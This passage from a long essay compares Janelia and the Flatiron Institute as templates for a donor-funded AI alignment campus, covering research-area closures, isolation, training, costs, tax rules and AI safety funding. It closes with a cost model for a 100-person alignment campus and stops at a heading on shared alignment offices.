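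Other neuroscientists had mixed reactions. Philippe Mourrain, who studies *Danionella* at Stanford, told McMurray that the move made sense because neuroscience already relies too much on mice. Kenneth Miller of Columbia, who had not known of the fish before, thought it was the right choice for finding out how a nervous system produces behaviour. But Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington was dismayed that HHMI would put so much money into a "niche topic of uncertain value" when other scientists were struggling for funding. Mourrain's research benefits from the attention. Steinmetz was judging the project partly by what the money could do elsewhere, which seems a fair way to judge a charity.

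### The leaders' argument

Rubin told McMurray that the scientists in the closing areas were "first-rate", but that their research failed the test that "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen". This was his old deletion test, applied to a whole field. He had used similar reasoning years earlier to support a programme on the cell biology of neurons, when he told HHMI that Janelia would have the most impact by "doing important things that other people aren't doing".

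The argument is strongest for mouse research. Many university labs study mouse brains, often with sensors that Janelia gave them. Rubin said that when the campus opened, nobody else was focusing on neural circuits in the way Janelia wanted to. Janelia helped change that by sharing its tools. By the 2019 reasoning, Janelia should leave a field that others can now pursue, and a mouse lab that closes there may well reopen at a university with little loss to science.

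It is less convincing for 4D Cellular Physiology. In 2020 Janelia said it was "uniquely positioned" to make discoveries in this area. Less than six years later, its leaders decided that others would do the work anyway. They may have been wrong the first time, or other labs may have caught up unusually fast, but either explanation is a reason to doubt their ability to predict what only Janelia can do. They are now making the same kind of prediction about *Danionella*.

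Rubin and O'Shea had also argued for fixed terms on the grounds that managers cannot tell, at the time, when Janelia's involvement has stopped being worthwhile. HHMI's leaders made that judgement in 2026. They could reasonably reply that they had instead recognised a programme that was never distinctive, which is easier to judge than a slowly maturing field, and that waiting until 2037 would only make the mistake more expensive. But most of the area's new labs had existed for less than four years, and in Azoulay and colleagues' study of HHMI Investigators, the benefits of long funding took four or five years to appear. HHMI does not seem to have published a review of either area that would let outsiders check its decision.

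*Danionella* does not obviously pass the test either. Mourrain and Matthew Lovett-Barron, at the University of California, San Diego, already study it, and more labs have been taking it up each year. Lovett-Barron welcomed the news but was surprised by it, because so few people work on the animal. Other labs probably could not breed thousands of the fish, design microscopes for them and map a whole brain, so the case for Janelia depends on the size of the job, as it did for the fly wiring diagrams.

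### The group leaders' complaint

Two scientists who have to leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. Both asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. A group leader in Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience said, "All promises of long-term stability have been broken", and a scientist in 4D Cellular Physiology said, "I cannot trust HHMI anymore". The group leader said that four or five years gives a lab time to set up its experiments but not to turn them into papers that another employer would recognise.

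HHMI's terms are reasonable. Including the notice period, someone who started in early 2023 would have more than six years at Janelia, which is as long as many assistant professors have before a tenure decision.

But those last three years will be less useful than the first three. A group leader who wants a university job by mid-2029 would normally have to apply by the autumn of 2028, so her important papers need to be online in little more than two years. She will also have trouble hiring, because a postdoc who might have stayed for five years may avoid a lab that is closing. If her experiments need mice that take months to breed and train, she may have to drop the most ambitious one and publish whatever she can finish.

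Janelia encouraged its scientists to choose slow, risky problems. A biologist who had expected to leave after six years might have started with a project that would produce a paper in two. The people who followed Janelia's advice most closely therefore have the least to show for it now. Three years' notice helps them finish, but it came too late to affect which projects they chose in 2022 or 2023.

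Spruston acknowledged that the change was hard on people outside the new programme, and said HHMI was trying to make sure they "land on their feet". Rubin thought the decision was "absolutely the right one". He may be right about Janelia's science, but HHMI may still have obligations to people who relied on its earlier plan.

### A promise with only one party behind it

HHMI could redirect much of the campus at once because it pays for nearly everything there. If one agency stops funding mouse research, a university professor can apply to another and keep their job in the meantime. Janelia bans outside grants, so no other funder has a reason to object or a way to keep a lab open.

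HHMI may not have broken any formal commitment. The 15 years applied to a research area rather than to individual scientists, and any early-career group leader who arrived by mid-2024 can still complete a first five-year term by mid-2029. But these group leaders lost the chance to earn a second term through their own work, in a field that HHMI had said it would support into the 2030s. Scientists may move across the country because they expect such a chance, but that expectation is very hard to enforce.

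Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise that is worth making at first may no longer be worth keeping once other people have acted on it. In 2019 HHMI had good reason to make a 15-year commitment, because few researchers would begin a ten-year project with a sponsor who might lose interest after four. By 2026 the researchers had moved to Virginia and built their labs, and the money looked more useful elsewhere.

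Closing an area early was also fairly cheap for HHMI. If it had given 4D Cellular Physiology the $250 million in the competition notice, spread evenly over 15 years, about $187 million would have remained in June 2026. The extra transition money for six to eight labs comes to $6 million to $8 million, though HHMI must also keep those labs running while they wind down. HHMI could have made its promise more believable by committing to pay much more if it closed an area early. But a penalty large enough to prevent closure would have kept Janelia in fields its leaders no longer believed in, which fixed terms were supposed to prevent. A smaller penalty, such as a guaranteed second term somewhere else for anyone who passed an ordinary review, would have protected the scientists but not the research area.

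Fixed terms gave Janelia's research areas no more security than having none. Its two core areas, for tools and for computation, never had a 15-year guarantee, and both survived. In early 2026 Janelia was still recruiting tool-builders with the prospect of "long-term, high-risk science". Tool-builders can serve whatever subject HHMI chooses next, which seems to protect them better than a fixed term does.

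The *Danionella* project will need people who trust HHMI to keep to its plans. O'Shea hopes to understand a single behaviour in ten years, and somebody will have to spend much of that time building a microscope that can follow a swimming fish. Sensible candidates will ask what happens if HHMI changes its mind in year four, and may want a written commitment. Those who join anyway have good reason to publish early, seek first authorship and avoid projects that would be hard to explain to another employer. Rubin and O'Shea introduced fixed terms to prevent these habits.

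## Do standalone campuses suffer from isolation, few students and uniform thinking?

HHMI deliberately built Janelia away from universities. Rubin and O'Shea listed "geographical separation" from academic culture among the campus's distinguishing features, but acknowledged that isolation also does harm. A standalone campus may also train few students, and its scientists may come to think alike if one institution chooses and pays them all.

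### Living at Janelia

Ashburn is a suburb, and Dulles airport is 15 minutes from the campus, according to Janelia's *Research Facilities*. Even so, HHMI recalled in *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011) that when the campus opened, taxi drivers sometimes circled the local roads looking for it because their GPS devices didn't show it. A Metro station is now about 15 minutes away, and a free shuttle runs to Arlington, just outside Washington.

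HHMI tried to make it easy for people to stay on site. About a third of the scientists live there, according to Janelia, and the campus nursery is open from 7:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. The pub serves free coffee every day. The dining hall keeps mealtimes short so that the tables fill up, and the architects gave the main building only one dining area so that physicists and chemists would keep running into biologists. Rubin compared his recruits to people who joined communes in the 1970s, according to Metropolis' *The DNA of Science Labs*.

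Janelia's director and people who chose to work there have spoken well of it, but their comments don't show how many people were lonely, or how many turned down a job because their partner could not find one nearby. David Wong-Campos, a new group leader, told Janelia that when he came for his interview he felt "people really talk to each other a lot". Karel Svoboda praised the light in the glass building on rainy days. Rubin was pleased that families brought small children to the pub while scientists argued or played pool until late.

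Living on an employer's land also makes losing the job worse. A group leader whose lab closes may have to find a new apartment and a new nursery for her child at the same time.

### Visitors and conferences

Janelia has hosted more than 1,000 visiting scientists from 30 countries since 2007, according to Janelia's *Visiting Scientists*. That is a little over 50 a year. The programme supports outside researchers collaborating with a Janelia lab and helps with travel, visas, housing and research costs. Janelia reviews a proposal in four to eight weeks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most grant reviews take longer.

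Janelia's conferences and workshops bring in more than 1,000 people a year, averaging 60 per meeting, according to its *Fast Facts*. Registration, rooms and meals are free, and Janelia awards more than 175 travel scholarships annually. Conferences have at most about 70 participants, and organisers may accept only one person from a lab, according to Janelia's *About our conferences and workshops*. Accepting one person per lab should prevent a few big labs from taking most of the places.

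### Does distance matter?

Metropolis magazine reported that Janelia's planners worked from the idea that 80% of scientific breakthroughs begin in casual conversation. The magazine named no study to support the figure, which seems very hard to measure.

Better evidence comes from Paris, where labs on the Jussieu campus had to move during asbestos removal. They had limited choice about where they went, so new neighbours were not simply people who already wanted to work together. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) found that moving two labs close together made them 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. When neighbouring labs moved apart, their collaboration did not suffer. Distance therefore seems to matter most before people start working together.

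Boudreau and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned biomedical researchers at Harvard to 90-minute sessions for sharing information about their work. Being in the same session raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together by 75%, but only from 0.16% to 0.28%.

These findings suggest that visits can make up for some of a remote campus's distance, because a collaboration that starts in person can continue by video call. They also allow a rough estimate of what a conference achieves. A meeting of 60 people contains 1,770 possible pairs. If each pair gained as much as the Harvard researchers did, the meeting would produce about two extra collaborations. If five of the 60 worked at Janelia, only 275 pairs would include one Janelia researcher and one outsider,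 so Janelia would gain about one outside collaborator for every three meetings. A conference lasts longer than 90 minutes, so the true figure could be several times higher. Still, most of the benefit probably goes to the visitors, who meet one another. The visiting scientist programme is smaller but should do more to reduce Janelia's isolation, because everyone in it works with a Janelia lab.

It is less clear that having good colleagues nearby makes scientists more productive. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied German scientists whose colleagues the Nazi government had dismissed. Those who remained did not become measurably less productive, even after losing very eminent colleagues in their own department. But German professors of the 1930s may have depended less on nearby colleagues than a four-person Janelia lab does.

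### Flatiron's Manhattan offices

The Flatiron Institute is about a mile from New York University, and its scientists can attend a seminar at another institution and return to work the same afternoon. According to Williams, the institute's leaders hoped when it was new that it would become a hub for computational science that worked with nearby universities. Its many joint appointments suggest that it has.

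An employer's rules on pay, promotion and length of stay probably shape its culture more than its location does. Flatiron employs software engineers for the long term and promotes scientists for writing code. If Janelia's founders were right about academic culture, Flatiron should have trouble keeping university habits out, especially since many of its senior people are also professors. Janelia itself drifted toward ordinary academic behaviour because its scientists would eventually need university jobs wherever they lived.

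Two campuses are too few to settle the question, though, and they differ in much besides location.

### PhD students at Janelia

Neither campus grants degrees. Twenty-three students had earned PhDs for research at Janelia by 2019, or about two a year, with degrees from Cambridge, Chicago or Johns Hopkins. Another 12 graduate or medical students had visited for a year or more. If Janelia's 41 group leaders had been professors who each trained one PhD student every two years, they would have trained about 20 a year.

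Janelia now has two joint PhD programmes with Johns Hopkins, which awards the degrees (Janelia's *Joint Graduate Programs*). One is in neuroscience. The other, announced in October 2023, combines biology with fields such as engineering and computer science (Janelia, 2023). Janelia does not seem to have published a newer count of its graduates.

A neuroscience student spends her first year at Johns Hopkins, then moves to Janelia. She has a research mentor at Janelia and a second mentor at the university. The university mentor typically chairs her thesis committee, so someone outside HHMI has a formal role in judging her work. She can also work directly with the people who build microscopes and sensors, which Johns Hopkins' *Janelia Research Campus* presents as a major attraction.

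Janelia's supply of students depends partly on Johns Hopkins University. The Johns Hopkins neuroscience programme had 118 students across all its sites in August 2025, who took 5.9 years on average to finish, according to the university's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience*. The programme would need to admit about 20 people a year to stay at that size, but in 2025 it admitted eight of 726 applicants.

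Students also fit awkwardly into Janelia's schedule. A student who takes 5.9 years to graduate and spends the first in Baltimore will be at Janelia for almost five, the whole of a new group leader's first term. If the student counts toward the limit of two lab members, one of the two is still learning the job. A rodent lab that has to close by 2029 can hardly take on a new student.

### PhD students at Flatiron

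Flatiron can draw on students from nearby universities. Its scientists with joint posts can supervise students at their universities, and the institute takes interns, such as the New York University student who wrote most of the GPU version of FINUFFT. Its astrophysics center has also brought in PhD students from other universities for several months at a time. The university handles admissions, courses and examinations, and the student gets access to Flatiron's computers and programmers. This costs the institute little and works well if the university is a short subway ride away, whereas Janelia has to ask students to move.

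### What do students add?

Students are cheaper than other researchers. The student stipend at Johns Hopkins is $52,000, compared with $74,200 for a first-year postdoc at Janelia, although someone also has to pay the student's tuition.

Students also ask questions that experienced people have stopped asking, and they are less attached to the methods their supervisor made famous. When they graduate, they take what they learned to other labs. Janelia can mail a sensor to thousands of biologists, but a difficult technique often spreads only when someone who has used it for years gets a job elsewhere. Janelia's postdocs spread some techniques this way, and Rubin and O'Shea hoped that departing scientists would change the universities they joined.

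Having few students frees a campus from a lot of constraints. A student needs a project she can finish in a few years and call her own, so correcting errors in a fly's wiring diagram alongside 30 other people makes a poor thesis. Career staff can do that work without worrying about a degree. The campus also adds fewer people to an overcrowded job market.

Half of the people in Janelia's labs in 2019 were postdocs, and nearly all of them had learned to do research at a university. Janelia can train so few students because other institutions train thousands. In a young field with few experienced people, a campus without students would soon run short of recruits.

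### One funder and a few fields

On a campus with a single funder, a few people's tastes matter a great deal. Jim Simons told Williams that the foundation often got ideas from its scientific staff or outside advisers but wouldn't pursue something he or Marilyn didn't like. At Janelia, Rubin has helped choose the research subjects since before the campus opened.

Rubin also chose people for their willingness to take risks. He told Physics Today in 2004 that candidates needed an idea with a 20% chance of success, and that anyone whose idea had a 90% chance would have to come back with something "more adventuresome". This probably let in projects that a grant panel would have rejected. But a small group of managers still had to decide which unlikely ideas were promising, and such a group can share the same blind spots. Janelia's staff come from 50 countries, according to an undated Janelia flyer,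 but that does little to prevent shared blind spots if they all trained in the same few kinds of lab.

Rubin and O'Shea thought concentration was a strength, and wrote that working on a small number of hard problems had "allowed small labs to thrive". A lab of four people cannot do much alone, but it can borrow fly lines, a sensor and a wiring diagram from the lab next door if both study flies. If 48 labs studied 48 different subjects, they would have little to share, and Janelia would have to give up either its small groups or its ambitions.

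Working close together helps people collaborate, but it also seems to narrow what they work on. Catalini found that labs in Paris that moved close together became more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, while those that moved apart went in more independent directions.

Similar groups can also repeat one another's mistakes. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with data from separate, automated experiments. They focused on 2,493 claims with more than one published finding. Claims from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods were less likely to be replicated than claims from independent teams that had used different methods. The study did not examine who funded the research, and nobody seems to have compared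 the range of ideas at a campus like Janelia with that of similar scientists who have many funders.

Powerful scientists can narrow a field too. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers. Janelia's policy of changing research areas is another way to make room for newcomers, as long as the same people don't choose every new area.

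Uniform thinking at Janelia matters little to neuroscience as a whole, because thousands of labs elsewhere have other funders. Many of those labs study mice, and Philippe Mourrain has complained that neuroscience relies too heavily on them. That is a reason to welcome 100 people working on a transparent fish, even though it makes the campus less varied. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that his "nightmare failure scenario" was for people to say, 20 years on, that HHMI had built another Whitehead or Salk Institute, because HHMI already supported scientists at both. A narrow campus can make a large field more diverse, but only if the field has plenty of other money and people.

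### Is AI safety research too insular?

Alignment research has far fewer funders than neuroscience. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI had built their own system for training, funding and publishing research, and had lost some of the benefits of universities. The criticism is, if anything, more credible because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the most prominent donor in the article.

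Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Together with a small circle of like-minded donors, many with ties to the effective altruism movement, it also pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders and staff of AI companies may be friends, housemates or couples. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

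The critics think this affects the research. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model. University researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the subject's popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

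In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism of research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers who badly wanted the apes to succeed read too much into anecdotes. They noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the danger seriously and asked for better controls and clearer hypotheses.

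Alignment researchers have reasonable answers to the charge of isolation. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that three months in AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers throughout machine learning, not only in alignment, now post papers online before review. Universities can rarely afford the computing power for work on the largest models. For years, most academics also dismissed alignment. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said they had considered it "very fringe". Its early researchers therefore had little choice but to rely on one another.

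Speed is a good reason to post a paper before review, but not to skip review altogether or overlook what a nearby university department has already published. When Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, they gave three reasons, of which only the last has much to do with urgency. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

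The old hostility is also fading. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A MATS trainee can start useful work much sooner than a PhD student. But a Johns Hopkins professor chairs a Janelia student's thesis committee, and few alignment trainees have to satisfy anyone so far outside their own circle.

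A better location would not do much by itself either. Many alignment researchers already work in Berkeley, close to one of the world's leading computer science departments, and the university has had an alignment center since 2016. Janelia's scientists had to fly outsiders in to meet them, while alignment researchers in Berkeley have outsiders a short walk away. They would mainly have to hire these people, ask them to review papers, and listen when they object.

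## What do the two campuses cost, and could AI safety donors pay as much?

Janelia cost about $500 million to build and costs at least $130 million a year to run. The Flatiron Institute, which needs no laboratories, costs roughly $71 million a year. A donor thinking of copying either one should keep capital costs (buildings and equipment) separate from running costs. Every four years, HHMI spends at least as much on running Janelia as it did on building it.

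### Building Janelia

HHMI borrowed the money for the campus. In February 2003 it issued $500 million of tax-exempt bonds, due in 2038, according to HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the years ended August 31, 2025 and 2024*. It has since borrowed more to expand.

| Year | Purpose | Amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | The original campus | $500 million |
| 2009 | 60 apartments | $23.0 million |
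| 2013 | 86 apartments | $33.1 million |
| 2019 | 101 apartments | $51.8 million |
| 2022 | Research and support space | $119.6 million |
| Total | | $727.5 million |

The 2022 figure leaves out $40.4 million that HHMI used to refinance an older debt. In August 2025, $67.3 million of the 2022 money was still in escrow. The total also isn't adjusted for inflation, and $500 million in 2003 would be well over $800 million today.

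The apartments cost about $437,000 each, if the bonds covered the whole price. Housing is part of the cost of building a suburban campus where scientists are meant to live.

HHMI could have paid for Janelia in cash, but borrowing has been a good deal. In its 2025 fiscal year, it paid $12.6 million in interest on the original bonds, an effective rate of 2.54%. Its investments returned $3.08 billion that year, about 12% of its net assets at the start of the year, so HHMI did better by leaving the $500 million invested. A new charity without a large endowment could not expect to borrow at such a low rate.

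### Running Janelia

The $130 million annual budget figure comes from the undated Janelia flyer that lists a staff of about 600. The flyer also includes a call for ideas for Janelia's next research area. HHMI was running a competition for those ideas in 2019 and early 2020, so the figure is probably six or seven years old.

HHMI's accounts do not give a newer figure for Janelia because they combine its spending with that of the Investigators under medical research, which cost $846.5 million in fiscal 2025. There are two rough ways to update the flyer's figure. Janelia accounted for just under 15% of HHMI's operating budget in 2019, and 15% of HHMI's total expenses in fiscal 2025 would be $157 million. Alternatively, if Janelia's costs have risen with American consumer prices, by somewhat more than a quarter, its budget would now be about $165 million. Both methods assume that Janelia has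 not grown or shrunk much, which fits its steady number of labs. A current budget of about $160 million seems reasonable.

The full cost may be higher, because an operating budget often leaves out interest and depreciation (the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment). Interest on all of Janelia's bonds came to nearly $22 million in fiscal 2025. HHMI spreads the cost of a building over 35 years, so depreciation on the original campus is about $14 million a year. If the budget excludes both, Janelia costs almost $200 million a year.

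Janelia's $130 million budget works out to about $217,000 for each of its 600 employees, or $267,000 with the updated budget. Those employees include cooks and groundskeepers. Divided among the roughly 350 scientists Janelia had in 2019, $130 million is about $370,000 per scientist, which is a better guide to the cost of adding one.

### What Flatiron costs

Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, puts Flatiron's yearly expenses at $71.4 million. The figure seems to come from the Simons Foundation's tax return for 2024, where the foundation had to list its largest in-house activities. It is plausible given the return for 2021, when the foundation reported spending $49.3 million on its largest in-house activity, almost certainly Flatiron. An increase of 45% in three years is steep, but the neuroscience center opened in 2021 and had to hire most of its staff.

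If Flatiron has about 250 researchers, $71.4 million comes to about $286,000 each, which is less than Janelia spends per scientist. The headcount is an estimate, so the true amount per researcher could easily be $50,000 higher or lower.

Flatiron's capital cost is harder to find because the Simons Foundation reports its property as a whole. At the end of 2021, the foundation's land, buildings and equipment, including its headquarters, had cost $603.9 million. By the end of 2025, this property had a book value of $368.2 million, according to the foundation's *Annual Report* (2025). Flatiron's share must be smaller than either number.

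The foundation also spent $11.8 million in 2021 on property and equipment for its charitable work, probably including computers for Flatiron. Its depreciation that year was $30.9 million. If most of that depreciation was Flatiron's and the $71.4 million excludes it, the institute's full cost approaches $100 million a year.

### The endowment each campus needs

A campus that costs $130 million a year would need an endowment of $2.6 billion if the endowment paid out 5% of its value each year ($130 million ÷ 0.05).

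| Campus | Yearly cost | Endowment at 5% | Endowment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia, from the flyer | $130 million | $2.6 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Janelia, updated estimate | $160 million | $3.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Flatiron | $71.4 million | $1.43 billion | $1.79 billion |

These sums exclude the cost of building the campus. They also assume that investments earn the payout rate plus inflation over the long run. If inflation averages 2.5%, a 5% payout requires a 7.5% return after fees, which is possible, but a cautious trustee would not promise it.

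HHMI's total expenses in fiscal 2025 were about 4.1% of its net assets at the start of the year. An endowment to support Janelia on its own would take only about a tenth of HHMI's assets, so HHMI can keep the campus going through a financially bad decade. An endowment for Flatiron would take almost a third of the Simons Foundation's assets.

The Simons Foundation also spends faster. It paid out $497.9 million for charitable purposes in 2023, nearly 11% of its assets at the end of that year, according to ProPublica's *Simons Foundation Inc*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns. Its net assets fell from $4.38 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.67 billion two years later. They recovered to $4.10 billion by the end of 2025, but that year the foundation received $269 million in new contributions and cut its expenses to $318 million. Flatiron is probably safe, since the foundation could reduce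 its grants first. But the foundation cannot keep spending at its 2023 rate forever without new gifts or excellent investment returns.

### Legal forms and spending rules

American tax law puts the two donors in different categories. HHMI is a medical research organisation, so it is not a private foundation and is exempt from most of the rules for them. To qualify, it has to conduct medical research itself, continuously and in conjunction with a hospital. Under Treasury regulations, it must either devote more than half of its assets to conducting medical research or spend at least 3.5% of its endowment on it each year.

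An institution that mainly gives grants to other organisations does not qualify. This helps explain why HHMI employs its Investigators even though they work at universities. Janelia qualifies easily because HHMI runs it. An alignment campus could not qualify because its research would not be medical.

The Simons Foundation is a private foundation, so it has to distribute roughly 5% of its investments each year. The costs of its own research count toward that amount. Its 2021 tax return shows the calculation.

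| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of assets not used directly for charitable work | $4,397.0 million |
| Subtract debt on those assets | −$78.0 million |
| Subtract a 1.5% allowance for cash | −$64.8 million |
| Remainder | $4,254.2 million |
| Take 5% | $212.7 million |
| Subtract taxes | −$18.4 million |
| Add back recovered grants and similar sums | +$5.6 million |
| Required distribution | $200.0 million |

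The foundation distributed $464.4 million, more than twice the requirement. It spent $309.6 million on grants, $143.0 million on its own operating costs, and $11.8 million on property and equipment. The operating costs covered grant administration and other programmes as well as Flatiron. Granted AI lists a similar requirement of $203.3 million for 2024.

The law therefore gives a foundation no reason to choose grants over an in-house campus. If a foundation buys a building and uses it for research, the purchase counts toward the required distribution, and the building's value is then excluded from the assets on which the 5% is calculated. A foundation that distributes more than it has to can carry the excess forward for five years.

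Private foundations also pay a 1.39% tax on their investment income, which cost the Simons Foundation $16.8 million in 2021. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the rate to as much as 10% for the largest foundations, but Congress left the increase out of the final law.

A donor starting an alignment campus could run it inside an existing foundation, as the Simons Foundation does. Another option is a private operating foundation, which has to spend most of its income on its own programmes. The main test is whether it spends at least 85% of its adjusted income or of the 5% figure, whichever is smaller. Its donors get the more generous tax deductions that apply to gifts to public charities. A campus with many donors could instead become a public charity, which has no 5% rule but normally has to show broad support.

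### How much do AI safety donors give?

Coefficient Giving, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is the largest established donor to AI safety. It gave more than $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025 by Transformer's count, or a little over $105 million a year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

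AI safety donors, including smaller ones, probably gave between $150 million and $200 million in 2025. This rough estimate depends on what counts as safety. The total includes policy work, training programmes and conferences, so technical research may get only about half. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

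At that level of giving, donors could not have supported a second Janelia. Janelia's estimated budget of $160 million would have used almost everything they gave to AI safety, and Flatiron's $71 million would have used around 40%.

Future giving may be much larger than in 2025, which is already a poor guide. The $160 million grant to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, is about as large as the estimated total for that year. But the biggest sums have only been promised, and most of their donors have not said how much will go to alignment.

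| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025 | Awarded, though recipients may get it over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledged in October 2025 for health research and AI resilience together |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their wealth | Pledged to charity in general |
| Other Anthropic shareholders | Unknown | Partly pledged, partly only expected |

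The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation pledged $25 billion but did not set a date for spending it. The pledge covers "AI resilience", which could include alignment but could also mean defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. One percent of the pledge would give an alignment campus $250 million.

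Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also said employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The company's public offering in November 2026 makes these pledges easier to keep, because the shares now have a market price and donors can eventually sell them. Insiders usually have to wait some months after an offering to sell, so most of the money is unlikely to reach researchers before 2027.

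Researchers may have to wait for the money even after a shareholder gives the shares away. Many wealthy people give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they later recommend grants. They get the tax deduction immediately, but American law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so counting such gifts as AI safety spending would be premature.

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders give $10 billion to charity and a tenth of it goes to technical alignment research. If the recipients spend 5% a year, this adds $50 million a year. If they spend it all over ten years, it adds $100 million a year before investment returns. Either amount would be a large increase for the field. If only a fiftieth goes to alignment, the amounts fall to $10 million and $20 million a year. Nobody outside the group of donors can yet say which share is closer to the truth.

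A campus funded with Anthropic or OpenAI stock would also have a conflict of interest that HHMI's endowment does not create, because it would be studying the company whose success determines its budget. If the campus found a serious fault in that company's models and the share price fell, its donors would have less to give. They could solve most of this problem by selling the shares early and investing in something else.

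### The price of a 100-person alignment campus

An alignment campus could be much smaller than Janelia. The table shows what three versions would cost, each with 70 researchers and engineers and 30 people in management, operations and support. The versions differ only in researchers' pay and computing.

| Yearly cost | Flatiron-style | Middle | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher salary | $170,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
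| GPUs per researcher | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Pay and benefits | $19.8 million | $31.1 million | $31.1 million |
| GPUs | $4.6 million | $15.3 million | $153.3 million |
| Paid use of companies' models | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Office | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Security | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Travel, visitors, legal and other costs | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
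| Total | $38 million | $60 million | $198 million |
| Endowment at 5% | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

**Pay.** The 30 support staff earn $130,000 on average in every version. Benefits add 25% to salaries, the same ratio as at HHMI in fiscal 2025. In the first version, researchers earn near the lower end of Flatiron's range for research scientists. That may be too little for people who could work at an AI company, so researchers earn $300,000 in the other versions. Donor-run institutes pay some people more than that. According to ProPublica, the director of Flatiron's astrophysics center earned $733,000 in 2023, and the co-director of its computing core earned $548,000.

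**Computing.** In the model, renting one GPU costs an assumed $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 for a full year (8,760 hours). Three GPUs per researcher is about what Flatiron has. The campus would also pay an assumed $50,000 per researcher to use companies' models, which could be too low if researchers hand much of their work to AI agents.

**Office and security.** The office costs $30,000 per person, including rent, food and maintenance. The Simons Foundation paid one security company just over $1 million in 2021, so the cost model includes $1 million for guards. It also includes $3 million for protecting computers and data. That would be far too little if an AI company let the campus keep a copy of a frontier model, which foreign intelligence services might try to steal.

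Pay is the largest cost in the first two versions, but computing dominates the third. With salaries at $300,000 and *g* GPUs per researcher, the yearly total in millions of dollars is about

44.6 + 1.53*g*.

Computing costs more than pay once each researcher uses more than about 20 GPUs. Each $100,000 increase in the average researcher's salary adds almost $9 million a year. If the campus had to pay researchers an average of $1 million to compete with AI companies, the middle version would cost about $121 million, twice as much as before. Doubling the office budget would add only $3 million.

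A donor planning an alignment campus should therefore decide which experiments the campus will run before considering the building. Researchers who study small models or work on theory could manage with a few GPUs each, but a campus that trains its own large models could spend more than Janelia with a sixth as many staff.

The campus could buy its GPUs instead of renting them, but it would have to keep replacing them. HHMI spreads the cost of equipment over only five years, so $500 million of GPUs would cost $100 million a year, compared with about $14 million a year for a $500 million building.

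### Could donors afford it?

The middle version, at $60 million a year, would have cost about a third of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. The same money could pay for 200 grants of $300,000 each year, so a campus would have to be considerably better than those grants to justify taking so much of the field's money. It would be easier to justify if the new fortunes arrive, because the campus could then grow without donors cutting existing grants.

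Donors also do not have to endow a campus forever. HHMI wants its programmes to last indefinitely, but people who expect the most important years for alignment to come soon have little reason to save for 2060. Running the middle version for ten years would cost $600 million at constant prices. If the unspent money earned 5% a year above inflation, the donor would need only about $463 million at the start, compared with $1.2 billion for a permanent endowment.

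If the donor gave the money for all ten years in advance to a separate charity that the donor did not control, closing the campus early would also be much harder. Janelia's group leaders lacked that protection because HHMI kept the money for their research areas in its own endowment.

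## How do shared offices for alignment researchers differ from a donor-owned campus?

Donors already fund shared offices for alignment researchers, which cost less than a donor-owned campus. These offices host people from many AI safety organisations without employing most of them or directing their research. Three well-known ones are Constellation and FAR Labs, both in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

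### Constellation

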